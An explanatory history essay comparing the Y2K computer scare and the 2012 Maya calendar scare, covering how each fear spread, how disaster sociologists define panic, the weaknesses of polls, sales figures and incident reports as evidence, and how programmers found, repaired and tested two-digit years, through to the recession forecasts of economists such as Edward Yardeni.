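# The Year 2000 Computer Scare and the 2012 Maya Calendar Scare: How Two Dated Fears Spread, Ended and Bear on Warnings of Technological Catastrophe

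## Two predicted dates and what came of them

In the year 2000 computer scare and the 2012 Maya calendar scare, people in many countries expected trouble on a particular day, and some expected catastrophe. Both days, 1 January 2000 and 21 December 2012, passed quietly. Public alarm about a disaster predicted for a stated date can be called an "end-date panic", though whether either episode was a panic is less clear than the headlines of the time suggest.

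The computer scare, usually called Y2K, arose because many programs stored a year as its last two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer noticed the problem in 1958 and spent some twenty years trying, with little success, to interest programmers, manufacturers and the US government in it. In the 1990s the warnings came from consultants such as Peter de Jager, and then from governments. Predictions ranged from wrong bills and late payments to local power cuts and interrupted trade, and a fringe of survivalists expected civilisation to collapse. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote that it expected some disruption, had no data pointing to a nationwide collapse, and could not predict what would happen.

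Governments and companies meanwhile checked their systems, repaired or replaced the faulty ones, and tested the results, work known as remediation. The systems scientist Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, cites worldwide cost estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), hundreds of computer problems came to light in the weeks after the rollover from 1999 to 2000, but technicians corrected most of them quickly and none caused serious disruption.

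The 2012 scare began with an interpretation of the Long Count, an ancient Maya calendar that counts days from a starting point in 3114 BC. One of its units is the bak'tun, which lasts 144,000 days, or about 394 years, and the thirteenth bak'tun ended on 21 December 2012. In 1966 the archaeologist Michael Coe suggested that the Maya had expected the world to be destroyed at that point, but later specialists found no such prophecy in the inscriptions. From the 1970s, writers of the New Age, a loose spiritual movement that expected a coming change in human consciousness, took up the date and mostly predicted a transformation. Predictions of deadly catastrophe spread later, largely online. One claimed that an imaginary planet called Nibiru would strike the Earth or pass close to it. The German broadcaster DW (2012) reported that on the day, thousands of people gathered at Chichen Itza in Mexico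 to greet the sunrise, and Maya priests lit fires at Tikal in Guatemala.

The two histories overlap by several decades.

| When | Date concerned | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2000 | Bob Bemer notices that two-digit years will become ambiguous |
| 1966 | 2012 | Michael Coe suggests that the Maya expected the world to end with the thirteenth bak'tun; his original date for this is 24 December 2011 |
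| 1975 | 2012 | New Age authors link the end of the cycle to a change in human consciousness |
| 1983 | 2012 | Robert Sharer's revised conversion table gives 21 December 2012, which New Age authors adopt |
| 1993 | 2000 | Peter de Jager publishes "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper *Computerworld* |
| April 1998 | 2000 | The US Senate creates its special committee on the problem |
| 1 January 2000 | 2000 | The rollover brings many small faults and no serious disruption |
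| 2001 | 2012 | Robert Bast publishes the first online articles on a possible doomsday in 2012 |
| 2009 | 2012 | Roland Emmerich's disaster film *2012* reaches cinemas |
| 21 December 2012 | 2012 | The thirteenth bak'tun ends; crowds celebrate at Maya sites |

In both stories a real counter passed a round number, but only the computer date could cause harm by itself. Most of what anyone can learn by comparing the two outcomes depends on that difference. A billing program calculates with the stored year, so a wrong year produces a wrong bill whether or not anybody believes in the problem. No physical process uses the Long Count, so the end of a bak'tun could affect events only through people who had heard of it and behaved differently as a result. The calendar date became frightening because of how modern writers read it. An engineer in 1998 could set a computer's clock forward, watch it fail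 and repair it, while in 2012 there was nothing to test or repair.

### Belief, worry and action

Shortly before the Maya date, The Independent (2012) described the United States as heading into "full blown panic mode". The word "panic" combines believing that a disaster is coming, worrying about it, and acting because of it, though these need not occur together.

Polls that asked separately about people's expectations, concern and preparations found that these differed. In August 1999, Gallup (1999) found that a large majority of Americans expected the computer fault to cause some problems, a much smaller group said they were concerned, and about half planned no precautions. These answers are consistent, since most of those who expected problems expected minor ones. Preparations can also increase when there is little fear of serious harm. By December 1999, Gallup found very little fear of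 serious economic damage, yet more people than a year earlier planned to stockpile food and water.

A Chicago poll from the same month suggests one reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999), a substantial portion of the people polled expected no computer problems but wanted supplies in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets. People who trust a bank may likewise queue to withdraw their money because they fear that other depositors will empty it. Counting the people who bought tinned food therefore overstates how many expected computers to fail.

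The 2012 evidence is loose in the same way. Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012), a poll for Reuters in 21 countries, asked whether the Maya calendar marked the end of the world and, separately, whether respondents had felt anxiety or fear because the world was going to end that year. China had the largest share of believers and Russia the largest share of anxious people. Purchases are even weaker evidence of conviction. The Moscow Times' *Tomsk Residents Buying Up 'Emergency Kits' for Doomsday* (2012) reports that a Siberian wedding agency sold the kits, which included sprats, buckwheat and vodka. Some buyers may have been frightened, but others were surely buying a joke present.

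### What disaster sociologists mean by panic

Sociologists who study disasters use "panic" more narrowly than journalists do, and many would rather not use the word at all. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, sorts the definitions into two groups. The older one, close to everyday speech, equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The other defines it as flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. Researchers in the second group add that people panic only when they think they can still escape. Crews in sunken submarines and miners behind a collapsed tunnel, who see no way out, do not panic in this sense. The sociologist Neil Smelser combined the two definitions by calling panic "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which is broad enough to include investors who sell in a crash.

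Field research has found very little panic in disasters. Quarantelli writes that most scholars agree it is rare, brief and confined to a handful of people. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, agrees, and says people believe otherwise because survivors who report panic usually mean that they were afraid. People in burning buildings and crashed aircraft feel terror but still tend to queue and help the person next to them. Clarke concedes that nobody has a full statistical survey of disasters. The evidence comes from several decades of field studies, which are much better than anecdotes but leave room for exceptions.

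Quarantelli reviews a study of a panic that existed almost entirely in media reports. A Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant. Within an hour other media were describing widespread panic, and newspapers later added stories of people fleeing. When Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues systematically surveyed the population, they found that fewer than one listener in ten had believed the broadcast at all and fewer than one in a hundred had acted on it. They found nobody who had fled.

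Neither date caused anything close to mass flight. The best test is Bugarach, a French village of about 200 people that, according to an internet rumour, would survive the apocalypse of 2012. The rumour included both things the theory requires, a threat and a place of escape. There had been many stories of people flocking to the village, but the reporter for GBH's *In a French Village, Protection From the Apocalypse* (2012) found no one on the streets less than two weeks before the date. Closer to the day, hundreds of journalists came looking for doomsday believers, who "failed to turn up in large numbers", according to DW (2012). This is weaker evidence than the GBH report, because few people apart from the media were able to reach Bugarach on 21 December.

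For Y2K, the nearest equivalent to flight would have been a run on the banks. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, feared one, but it did not happen. Clarke also quotes John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K effort, as saying that public overreaction was one of the biggest problems left once the infrastructure looked safe. Officials were therefore predicting a panic, and that prediction failed too. The definition based on fear also fits Y2K badly because the fault was real, so the fear was not groundless even where it was excessive.

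### The evidence and its weak points

If "panic" is the wrong word for most of what happened, we need evidence of what did happen, and each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way.

Polls come closest to recording belief and worry, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In August 1999 Gallup asked half of its sample an open question about precautions and read the other half a list that included stockpiling food and water. Far more people in the second group said they would stockpile. The Ipsos poll asked people to agree or disagree with ready-made statements, which makes mild agreement easy, and most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Its respondents also came from an online panel, so they had access to the internet, where the rumour spread.

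People who planned to stockpile did not necessarily do so. In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), taken the day after the rollover weekend began, most Americans said they had done nothing to prepare, and fewer recalled having worried than Gallup had found concerned the summer before. Some of that gap may come from differences in question wording, and some is probably hindsight, since by 2 January it was easy to remember having been calm. Recollections seem to have changed further over the following decades. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K many years later, they remembered other people as far more concerned than they had been themselves, and few remembered stockpiling supplies.

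Sales and cash figures show what people did but not why. Grocery sales rose in December 1999, and an economist quoted in Supermarket News (2000) inferred from the total that stocking up for Y2K was the likely cause. Local reports were mixed. Deseret News' *Y2K hoarding?* (1999) found that most stores saw no rise, although a hardware shop in Michigan had sold out of kerosene heaters. Sellers also have a motive to exaggerate, and The Independent's claim about American panic relied on a survival bunker maker's account of its own sales.

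Cash looks like a firmer measure, but the two accounts of it conflict. Lambert and Stanton, both on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that currency in circulation rose sharply before the rollover and fell quickly afterwards, and they attribute this to the public's wish for extra cash. *No big dash for cash, so funds head to Fed* (Deseret News, 2000) reports that most of the extra money never left the banks' vaults. The statistic cannot settle the disagreement, because "currency in circulation" includes the cash in commercial banks' vaults as well as dollars held abroad. It rises when banks fill their vaults in case customers become nervous, even if those customers withdraw no extra cash.

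Official incident reports undercount small faults, though a large one would have been hard to hide. The reports depended on organisations disclosing their own failures, and the Senate committee saw no incentive for companies or countries to do so. It had already compared self-reporting before the date to letting students grade their own tests. After the date, Britain, Germany and Australia were among the countries that reported no incidents to the international body collecting them, while reliable news services carried reports of incidents in those same countries. In the United States, Umpleby writes, the central reporting office accepted only failures above a certain threshold, so that minor ones would not swamp it. Officials also had a stake in the verdict. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) credited the "global Y2K team" with averting significant disruption. That may well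 be right, but the Center had coordinated the work between countries and so was judging its own performance.

There was no such register for 2012, because there were no such incidents to record. The closest official record is of detentions in China, where police held people for spreading rumours about the end of the world. Many of them reportedly belonged to a fringe Christian group. The number of detentions depends at least as much on police policy toward the group as on how far the rumour spread.

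News stories are the most plentiful evidence but the least reliable guide to how common anything was. An accurate story about one family with a bunker does not show how many others had one. The Senate committee complained in early 1999 that even the most reputable outlets either dwelt on a handful of survivalists or played the problem down as a hoax designed to sell computer equipment. Later that year, officials had grounds to expect few disruptions, but the press gave this little coverage. Umpleby reports that when journalists were asked why, they answered that good news is no news.

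### What a date makes testable

These sources are weak, but they are more useful for studying a dated fear than an undated one. When someone warns of a catastrophe within the next few decades, as many who warn about artificial intelligence do, there is no set day on which to check the warning, and each quiet year is compatible with it. A prediction for 21 December 2012 was plainly false by the 22nd. Pollsters can also plan surveys before and after a known date. Umpleby points out that societies around the world faced the same Y2K threat at the same time, so researchers can compare places that prepared thoroughly with places that did not.

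The test has limits. Believers can move the date, as proponents of Nibiru did when the planet failed to arrive in May 2003, the date they first gave. The harm may also fall outside the named date. Some Y2K faults occurred before 2000, for instance when card machines read credit cards with expiry dates in the new century, and the Senate committee expected others on 29 February and at the end of business quarters.

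A dated warning is harder to judge when people act on it before the date arrives. A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts the action that keeps it from coming true. Nobody in 2012 did anything that could have diverted a planet, so the quiet day was direct evidence against the prediction. By 1999, however, large numbers of programmers had been making repairs for years. A quiet 1 January 2000 is what one would expect if their repairs had succeeded or if the fault had never been very dangerous. Telling which was true requires other evidence, starting with what happened in the countries and firms that had repaired little.

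## The two-digit year: the fault, the warnings and the repair, 1958 to 1999

The fault that programmers spent the late 1990s repairing began as a way of saving space. In the 1950s and 1960s businesses kept their records on punched cards with 80 columns, each holding one character. If a customer record included a date of birth, the date the account opened and the date of the last payment, the three dates took up 24 columns with four-digit years and 18 with two-digit years. The six spare columns could hold part of an address, and might keep the record from running on to a second card that somebody would have to punch, store and feed into the machine. Clerks already wrote two-digit years on paper. As the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem pointed out, personal cheques used to come with the "19" printed on the date line.

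Memory inside the computer was expensive too. The committee put the price at around a dollar a byte (the space for one character) in the IBM 7094, a large machine of the early 1960s. Leaving the two century digits out of a table of a thousand dates saved about $2,000. By 1999 memory cost about a dollar per million bytes, so leaving them out saved a fifth of a cent.

Programmers kept using two-digit years after prices fell because new programs had to exchange files with old ones. A program could store four digits and remove two whenever it sent data to an older system, but the extra code cost money. Time's *The History And The Hype* gives IBM a large share of the blame. The company's System/360, the standard business computer of the 1960s, came with two-digit years, and by the end of the decade IBM's manuals and maintenance staff treated them as normal.

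Programmers knew that such software would fail in 2000, but they expected nobody to be running it by then. Alan Greenspan, who wrote programs of this kind long before he ran the Federal Reserve, said in 1998 that it had never entered his mind that they would last more than a few years. MIT Technology Review's column *Why 2K?* (1999) contains the same admission. But owners kept adding to the old programs. A payroll program that already handled the tax rules and the union agreements was easier to extend than to replace, and every extension made replacing it harder. The programs most likely to still be running in 2000 were therefore the ones companies depended on most.

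### How the dates go wrong

Subtracting two-digit years gave the right answer as long as every date fell in the 1900s. In 1999 a program calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 minus 65, which is 34. In 2000 the same calculation is 00 minus 65, or -65. If the program kept ages in a field with no place for a minus sign, the field stored 65 as the age of a 35-year-old.

The error varies with the birth year and can be small enough to miss. Someone born in 1948 turned 52 in 2000, but the faulty sum gives 48. For a person born in 1950 it gives 50, which is correct, so a company that tested its program only on that customer would have found nothing wrong. A crash reveals a fault at once, but the committee warned that some programs would instead produce bad figures that nobody noticed until much later, when users would have to correct the accumulated errors while still hunting for the cause.

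The same fault affects calculations of lengths of time. From 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 is seven years, but the committee reckoned that faulty programs might calculate it as 93 years or minus 7. A loan of $1,000 at 5 per cent simple interest accrues $350 in interest over seven years and $4,650 over 93.

Many programs only compare dates, and these fail as well. In 1997, a till that compared a credit card's two-digit expiry year with the current one treated a card expiring in "00" as almost a century out of date, because 00 is lower than 97. Such cards repeatedly crashed one American grocer's ten cash registers that year, and the grocer filed the first Y2K lawsuit. Sorting fails in the same way, because 00 comes before 99. A list that should run from oldest to newest starts with the newest entries, and a routine that should delete the oldest records to free space deletes the newest.

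A machine that reads 00 as 1900 also gets the day of the week wrong. The first of January 1900 was a Monday and the first of January 2000 was a Saturday, so an office door set to unlock on working days would have unlocked at the weekend.

The leap year was a separate problem that could affect even programs that stored all four digits. A year divisible by four is a leap year, but a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February and 2000 did. A program that included the exception for century years but not the 400-year rule would go straight from 28 February 2000 to 1 March and stay a day ahead from then on. A program that allowed for only 365 days had no date for 31 December, the 366th day of the year. Programs that treated every fourth year as a leap year happened to handle 2000 correctly and will not be wrong until 2100.

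All this applies to the large computers that ran accounts and payrolls, which depend heavily on dates. Date faults could also occur in embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and medical devices. Many of these chips only measure intervals, without using the calendar date. The committee thought that a relatively small share had the fault, but many were hard to reach or alter, and some were in equipment on which people's safety depended.

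### The warnings

Bob Bemer came across the problem while helping a group of Mormons put their family records on a computer. Genealogy crosses centuries, so an ancestor born in "42" might have been born in 1742 or 1842. According to Time, Bemer's answer was the picture clause, a feature of the business programming language COBOL that lets programmers state how many characters each piece of data may have. PIC 99 sets aside two digits for a year and PIC 9999 sets aside four. In a statement from late 1997, which the Computer History Museum holds among his papers, Bemer (2021) argued that nobody would have had a Y2K problem if programmers had typed PIC 9999. In The Irish Times' *The return of a living legend*, he also said that COBOL had allowed four-digit years all along and programmers had taken a shortcut.

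Bemer was defending his own invention, and he said little about the cost of storing two more bytes in every date in 1960. But his complaint is hard to dispute for a program written in 1985, when memory was cheap and the end of the century was fifteen years away.

Bemer's published warnings came after most of the habits had set. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* records that he failed to persuade the Nixon administration to declare 1970 "The Year of the Computer", and that in 1971 he published "What's the Date?" in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*. A 1979 article in the magazine *Interface Age* reached more people. It advised, "Don't drop the first two digits", and explained that the program might fail from ambiguity. The International Organization for Standardization adopted a four-digit date standard in the 1970s, and the Pentagon promised to change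 over around 1974, but Time reports that the Pentagon then did nothing.

Brokers made the first large repairs in the 1980s because their programs handled dates further ahead than other people's. A thirty-year bond sold in 1980 matures in 2010, so a program that handled it had to process a date after 1999 two decades early. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent more than $20 million on the problem and hired 100 programmers. Brokers' programs were already failing, or about to fail, on current business, so repairs were much easier to justify than if the failures had been due in 2000.

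Peter de Jager noticed the problem in 1977 as a new computer operator at IBM, when he had to type the date into a banking system and saw that it would not work in 2000. Time reports that his manager laughed and told him it would not matter until he was 45. De Jager did not pursue it for more than a decade. In September 1993, *Computerworld* published his article "Doomsday 2000". Its opening, which RVS, a computing group at Bielefeld University, reproduced on its website, compares the profession to a driver who sees the crash coming and cannot stop. The article then argues more soberly that the standard date format was faulty, that fixing it would take billions of dollars' worth of programming, and that the profession's reluctance to face the problem mattered more than the dates themselves.

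By 1995 de Jager was giving more than 85 lectures a year, and Congress, the White House and the press took up the subject at about the same time. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997), he asked readers who knew nothing about computers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world going on strike on the same morning, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries. That exaggerates, since many programs never use a date, but it is easier to picture than a subtraction that gives a result with the wrong sign. *Time* suggests that people listened to de Jager after ignoring Bemer partly because the date was closer and partly because the language was more ominous.

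Both men had money at stake. Bemer by then ran a company that sold a repair method, and de Jager's website sold advertising. Their listeners could reasonably discount the tone of the warnings, but they could also check the claim by typing a date in 2000 into one of their own programs.

Many managers waited even though they had checked or could guess the result. A manager who paid for the repair in 1985 would have spent that year's money on a program that did what it had done before. The benefit would come fifteen years later, probably to a successor, and not at all if the company replaced the program first. James Jones of the Year 2000 Group, whom Gihyo's *Pacific Connection(英語)* quotes, called the work a large, unbudgeted expense that "has no sponsor". The Senate committee added that few people wanted their names on a repair that might fail, and that company boards thought the problem was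 technical and did not need an executive's attention.

Waiting in 1985 was therefore defensible, but it became expensive because nearly everyone waited, and in the late 1990s they all needed the same scarce programmers before the same day. The committee reprinted *Business Week*'s comparison of large firms' earlier and later estimates of their own repair costs. AT&T's estimate rose from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, but Xerox's rose only from $116 million to $135 million. Some of the increase may have come from firms finding more faults once they looked, which is another drawback of looking late.

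### Four ways to repair a date

Programmers had to find the dates before they could repair anything. The committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs and counted more than 500 programming languages in use, so no single tool could do the job. Often nobody could read the program. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into object code for the machine to run. Bemer complained that old source code was badly documented and that its writers had mostly died or "moved to Philadelphia". By some estimates, he added, up to 40 per cent of it had vanished, leaving only the object code. That figure deserves caution, because Bemer was selling a method that worked directly on object code. At the time of the Irish Times interview, the method covered only IBM mainframes running one version of COBOL. But he was right that dates are hard to recognise. A programmer who finds 030405 cannot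 tell from the digits alone whether they are a date or, if they are, which pair is the year.

The thorough repair was expansion, which gave every year four digits. Programmers widened the date fields in the stored files, converted the existing records, and then changed every program, screen and printed form that used them. Widening one field moves everything after it. If a six-digit date fills the first six columns of a record, the customer's name begins in column 7, and after expansion it begins in column 9. A program that hasn't been updated will then read the last two digits of the date as the start of the name. All the programs that shared a file therefore had to change together, or the company had to keep both a two-digit and a four-digit copy of the data until the last program was ready. Expansion was slow and expensive, but four-digit years will work through 9999.

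A neater version stored the full year in the old space. Two digits stored as characters take up two bytes, and two bytes used as a single binary number can count to 65,535, so the layout of the file did not have to change. Programmers still had to change every program that read the file, and a clerk who printed out the raw record could no longer read the date.

Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. In the committee's example, the program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. It then reads our customer's birth year, "65", as 1965 and the current year, "00", as 2000, and calculates the age as 35. Windowing suited firms that had started late because it changed a few lines in each program and left the stored data as it was.

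The weakness of windowing is that two digits can only cover a hundred years. With a cut-off at 50, a program reads a birth year of 1945 as 2045. A firm with elderly customers might prefer to read only 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which works for anyone born from 1920 onwards but stops working in 2020. The software engineer Glass objected that each company would choose its own cut-off, so one firm might read "55" as 1955 and another as 2055, which would cause problems when they exchanged files. The windows would also close in different years, so there would be less warning next time. In his view, firms that chose windowing were paying now and would pay again later, and he called it "very bad advice". Windowing was still a sensible choice for a program due for replacement in 2003, provided that somebody did replace it. The two-digit year had become a problem because people in 1965 also assumed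 that their programs would be replaced in time.

Some programmers avoided the fault by subtracting 28 from every year before the program calculated and adding 28 to every year in the result. The year 2000 becomes 72, the birth year 1965 becomes 37, and 72 minus 37 gives the correct age of 35.

The number has to be 28 for every date to keep its weekday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each date falls one weekday later than the year before, or two later when a 29 February comes in between. Over 28 years, dates move forward by 28 weekdays plus seven for the leap days, which makes exactly five weeks. Leap years line up as well, because 28 is a multiple of four. Like 2000, 1972 was a leap year that began on a Saturday. The pattern holds from 1901 to 2099, since 2000 kept its leap day. It does not cover holidays that follow the moon, such as Easter, which fell on 2 April in 1972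 and 23 April in 2000.

The shift works only for dates from 1928 to 2027, because the shifted years must all fall within one century. A pensioner born in 1920 has a shifted birth year of "92" and, in 2000, a calculated age of minus 20. The system must also subtract 28 years from the dates in every incoming file and add 28 years to those in every outgoing file. If any connection omits this step, the dates it passes on are wrong by 28 years.

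The cheapest method was to leave the program alone and set the machine's clock back. Going back 28 years kept the weekdays right, though a shift of that length was not always necessary. Europhysics News (1999) reported that engineers had set back the clock of the feedwater control system at a nuclear plant. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that technicians at a federal building in Omaha set the clock of a faulty door-security system to 1972, after which it worked normally. This method works for a door or a valve, which doesn't depend on the true year, but not for a program that compares the clock with stored dates, because 72 minus 65 gives our 35-year-old an age of seven. Anyone who reads the machine's log must also know that the year is false, and a clock set to 1972 in January 2000 reaches the end of 1999 in December 2027.

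A firm could also replace a system instead of repairing it. Europhysics News noted that if a plant was going to replace a system within a few years anyway, it could be cheaper to buy the new one early than to investigate the old one. But new products could also be faulty. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reported that a consultancy had tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could produce wrong or incomplete results in some circumstances. Some accepted a four-digit year on the screen but calculated with two digits, so a buyer who looked only at the screen would have thought them safe.

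### Triage and testing

Most organisations had started too late to repair everything, so they repaired the systems they could not operate without and left the rest for later. The Senate committee called this "triage", a term from battlefield medicine, and the American government called the systems in the first group "mission-critical". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the choice easier by separating two standards. A system was "compliant" if it handled dates correctly, but it could be "ready", meaning fit for continued use into 2000, without being fully compliant. Engineers could leave a logging program alone if its only fault was printing the wrong year on a report.

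Early forecasts of the repair work's progress were poor. In December 1997 Congressman Stephen Horn projected when 14 lagging federal agencies would finish at their current pace, giving 2019 for the energy and labour departments and 2012 for the defence department. Ed Yourdon, a software consultant whose newsletter is among Bemer's papers, concluded that the federal government would certainly not finish in time. By November 1998, however, 61 per cent of the government's mission-critical systems were compliant, and John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, expected about 85 per cent by the end of March 1999. Yourdon was extrapolating from the slowest part of the project, before the agencies had hired people and set priorities, and his experience led him to expect delays, since software projects usually slip. In February 1999 the Senate committee still expected some systems to miss the deadline.

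Other organisations chose to do nothing until something broke, a policy usually called "fix on failure". According to one survey the committee cited, more than 40 per cent of America's 14 million small businesses planned no action. Koskinen objected at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Y2K* (1999) that a firm that waited would probably find itself at the end of a long line of firms that had also waited, all wanting the same technicians. He conceded in the same testimony that many systems did not have the fault, and that small organisations could not afford to replace everything on a salesman's advice. He said they needed to check, and might then find little to do.

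In the basic test, testers set a system's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, let it run into the new year, and compared its output with results they knew to be right. They could then do the same for 29 February 2000. It was safest to test a separate copy of the system, but copies of large systems were very expensive, so some organisations tested the machines they were using.

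One such test went wrong at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in February 1999, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Brill (1999), *Risks of testing a nuclear power plant for Y2K compliance*. Analyses and simulations had suggested that the plant's software would handle the date change. When staff moved the clock ahead, the main monitoring system and its backup crashed, every screen went blank, and operators had to use manual procedures for seven hours. The Post attributed the failure to a technician who had set the test clock wrongly.

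At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's briefing on 11 February, its chair, Shirley Jackson, described what is almost certainly the same event, though she did not name the plant. She said the outage lasted five hours and disabled the safety parameter display, which gathers the readings that operators need most in an emergency. Alarm panels served as a backup, the reactor kept running, and the failure did not affect the system that shuts the reactor down. Two weeks later, a Commission official told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999) that the shutdown system at most American plants was analogue and had no date in it.

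The accident is weak evidence about the two-digit year, because the immediate cause was a person's mistake. It is better evidence about repair. Two monitoring systems that were meant to cover for each other failed together because staff had exposed both to the same wrong clock setting, and this happened after the plant had finished its modifications. Jackson drew some comfort from the date, as the plant had eleven months left to deal with what it had found. In October the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that Peach Bottom 3 was one of only two American reactors, out of 103, that still had repairs to finish. The remaining work was on operating and support systems, and the industry considered the reactor's safety systems ready.

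The electricity companies told the same Senate hearing that they had tested nearly 60 per cent of their most important operating equipment and had found fewer faults than they expected, most of them minor. They planned two industry-wide drills, one on the night of 8 April 1999, before the 99th day of the year, and the other on the night of 8 September, before 9/9/99. Data-entry clerks had often typed a row of nines when a form required a date they didn't know, so some people worried that programs would mistake those days for blank entries.

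Testing machines one at a time could not show how several failures would combine. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the hearing that nobody had yet reported a chip or program whose failure could by itself cause a catastrophic chemical accident. He could not say what might happen if several control systems failed at once, or if one failed during a power cut. Banks faced a similar question and tried to answer it by testing together, as at least 190 banks in 19 countries did in June 1999.

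### Who made the laggards act

A company could repair all its own systems and still have to stop work because a supplier had not repaired theirs. AT&T's John Pasqua described his firm as one link in a chain in which everyone had to get it right. Large companies therefore wrote to their suppliers asking them to certify that their systems would work in 2000. Suppliers that were not ready risked losing business. In a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini, 87 per cent of respondents said they were very or potentially likely not to deal with non-compliant suppliers and partners. This pressure could reach small firms that no regulator ever visited.

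The certificates were less useful as information. A supplier that promised its systems were safe might face a lawsuit if they failed, and some projections put the total cost of litigation as high as $1 trillion. Lawyers told their clients to say as little as possible, which Koskinen called "crummy legal advice". Publicly traded companies were no more forthcoming with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which required them to tell shareholders about Y2K risks. Many companies indicated to Senate staff, off the record, that they would rather pay the regulator's fine than see their share price drop.

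Congress tried to make it safer for companies to discuss their Y2K problems by passing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed on 19 October 1998. The act gave some legal protection to statements about Y2K that companies made in good faith. It also protected the confidentiality of their answers to official surveys, so that a trade association could collect frank answers and publish the totals. Companies with problems still had reason to hide them from customers. Four months after the signing, the Senate committee still rated disclosure as poor with few exceptions.

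Koskinen chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Clinton created in early 1998, three months after Senator Robert Bennett had written to him asking for a national "czar". The Council brought together 35 federal agencies and ran 25 working groups, one for each important part of the economy. It could press the agencies directly, but it had no authority over most private companies, so it relied on them to compare themselves with one another. When a trade body published a survey, each company could see whether it was ahead of the average or behind. The most effective device may have been a simple list. The council that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid named every company that took part in its survey, and Koskinen observed that nobody wanted to appear as a non-participant. More than 96 per cent of some 3,000 companies joined to some extent. Joining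 did not mean that a company had made its repairs, but the grid council then went back to the companies that expected to miss its June deadline and asked them why.

Bennett had been holding hearings on banks since July 1997, but his banking subcommittee had no authority over hospitals or power companies. In April 1998 the Senate created the special committee to cover every sector. The committee could not write laws, though its members sat on other committees that could. It worked mainly through public hearings, where executives had to explain to senators how far their work had progressed. The committee concluded that it had "made a difference". That is plausible for the industries it called to testify, but there is no good way to measure it.

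The Council had even less to work with abroad. In December 1998 the United Nations invited national Y2K coordinators to New York, and about 120 countries sent representatives. The Senate committee reported that the meeting was the start of the work for some of them. In response to requests from that meeting, Koskinen announced the International Y2K Cooperation Center on 5 February 1999. It was the first body to coordinate preparations around the world, but it could only encourage repairs, not order them, and less than eleven months remained. Koskinen guessed that half the world's countries had taken no significant action. A World Bank survey of 139 developing countries, released in January 1999, found that 54 had a national programme and 21 were taking concrete steps to repair their computers.

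## Who feared the year 2000, and what they did about it

Programmers and managers did the repairs, but from 1997 a much wider public wanted to know what would happen if the work finished late. Economists, software consultants, preachers and senators made predictions that ranged from a few days of nuisance to the end of industrial society.

### The forecasters and their reasons

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities in New York, published some of the most quoted odds of a Y2K recession. He had spent ten years as one of Wall Street's most vocal optimists about share prices, which made his warnings harder to dismiss. In July 1997 he put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 30 per cent, and in November he told Congress it was 40. In March 1998 he raised it to 60 per cent in *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998), an online book that he kept revising. American Banker's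 *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998) reported that he had reached 70 by early July. He complained that the leaders of the eight largest industrial nations had recently put Y2K last among the 25 points in their summit statement.

Yardeni compared the threat to the oil crisis. American output fell 3.7 per cent in the recession of 1973 and 1974, and he thought a modern economy needed information as much as oil. He expected most systems to be ready, and he based his forecast of a recession on the minority that would not be. He admitted there was "nothing scientific" about the number, which he used to show how worried he was.

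His method of revising the estimate was better than the estimate itself. In January 1998 he announced that he would probably raise it to 60 per cent if the federal government's next progress report was as discouraging as the last, and in March, after reading the new report, he did. But those reports covered only federal agencies, and he had no equivalent for companies, so he assumed that the agencies were fairly typical. He also could not estimate how much output the economy would lose for each system that missed the deadline. The oil analogy was a poor substitute for that estimate, because an embargo lasts until a foreign government lifts it, whereas a technician can often repair a faulty program in hours or days.

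In March 1999 Yardeni cut the chance of a long global recession to 45 per cent. He told the Los Angeles Times that progress at home was part of the reason, though reports from overseas were bad (*Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever*, 1999). According to Chang (1999), in *Y2K Panic Waning As Deadline Nears*, he denied having changed his position and also saw a 25 per cent chance of a modest six-month recession. The two figures still add up to 70 per cent, but he had moved 25 points from a slump of one to three years to a much milder one. A later essay in The New York Review of Books gave his reduced figure as 60 per cent, which is either a mistake or a further revision. In mid-December he still predicted a steep drop in growth for early 2000, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005). Other economists were much calmer. Chang cites a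 Philadelphia Federal Reserve Bank survey in which 33 of them expected Y2K to hurt the economy in 2000 by 0.3 per cent on average.

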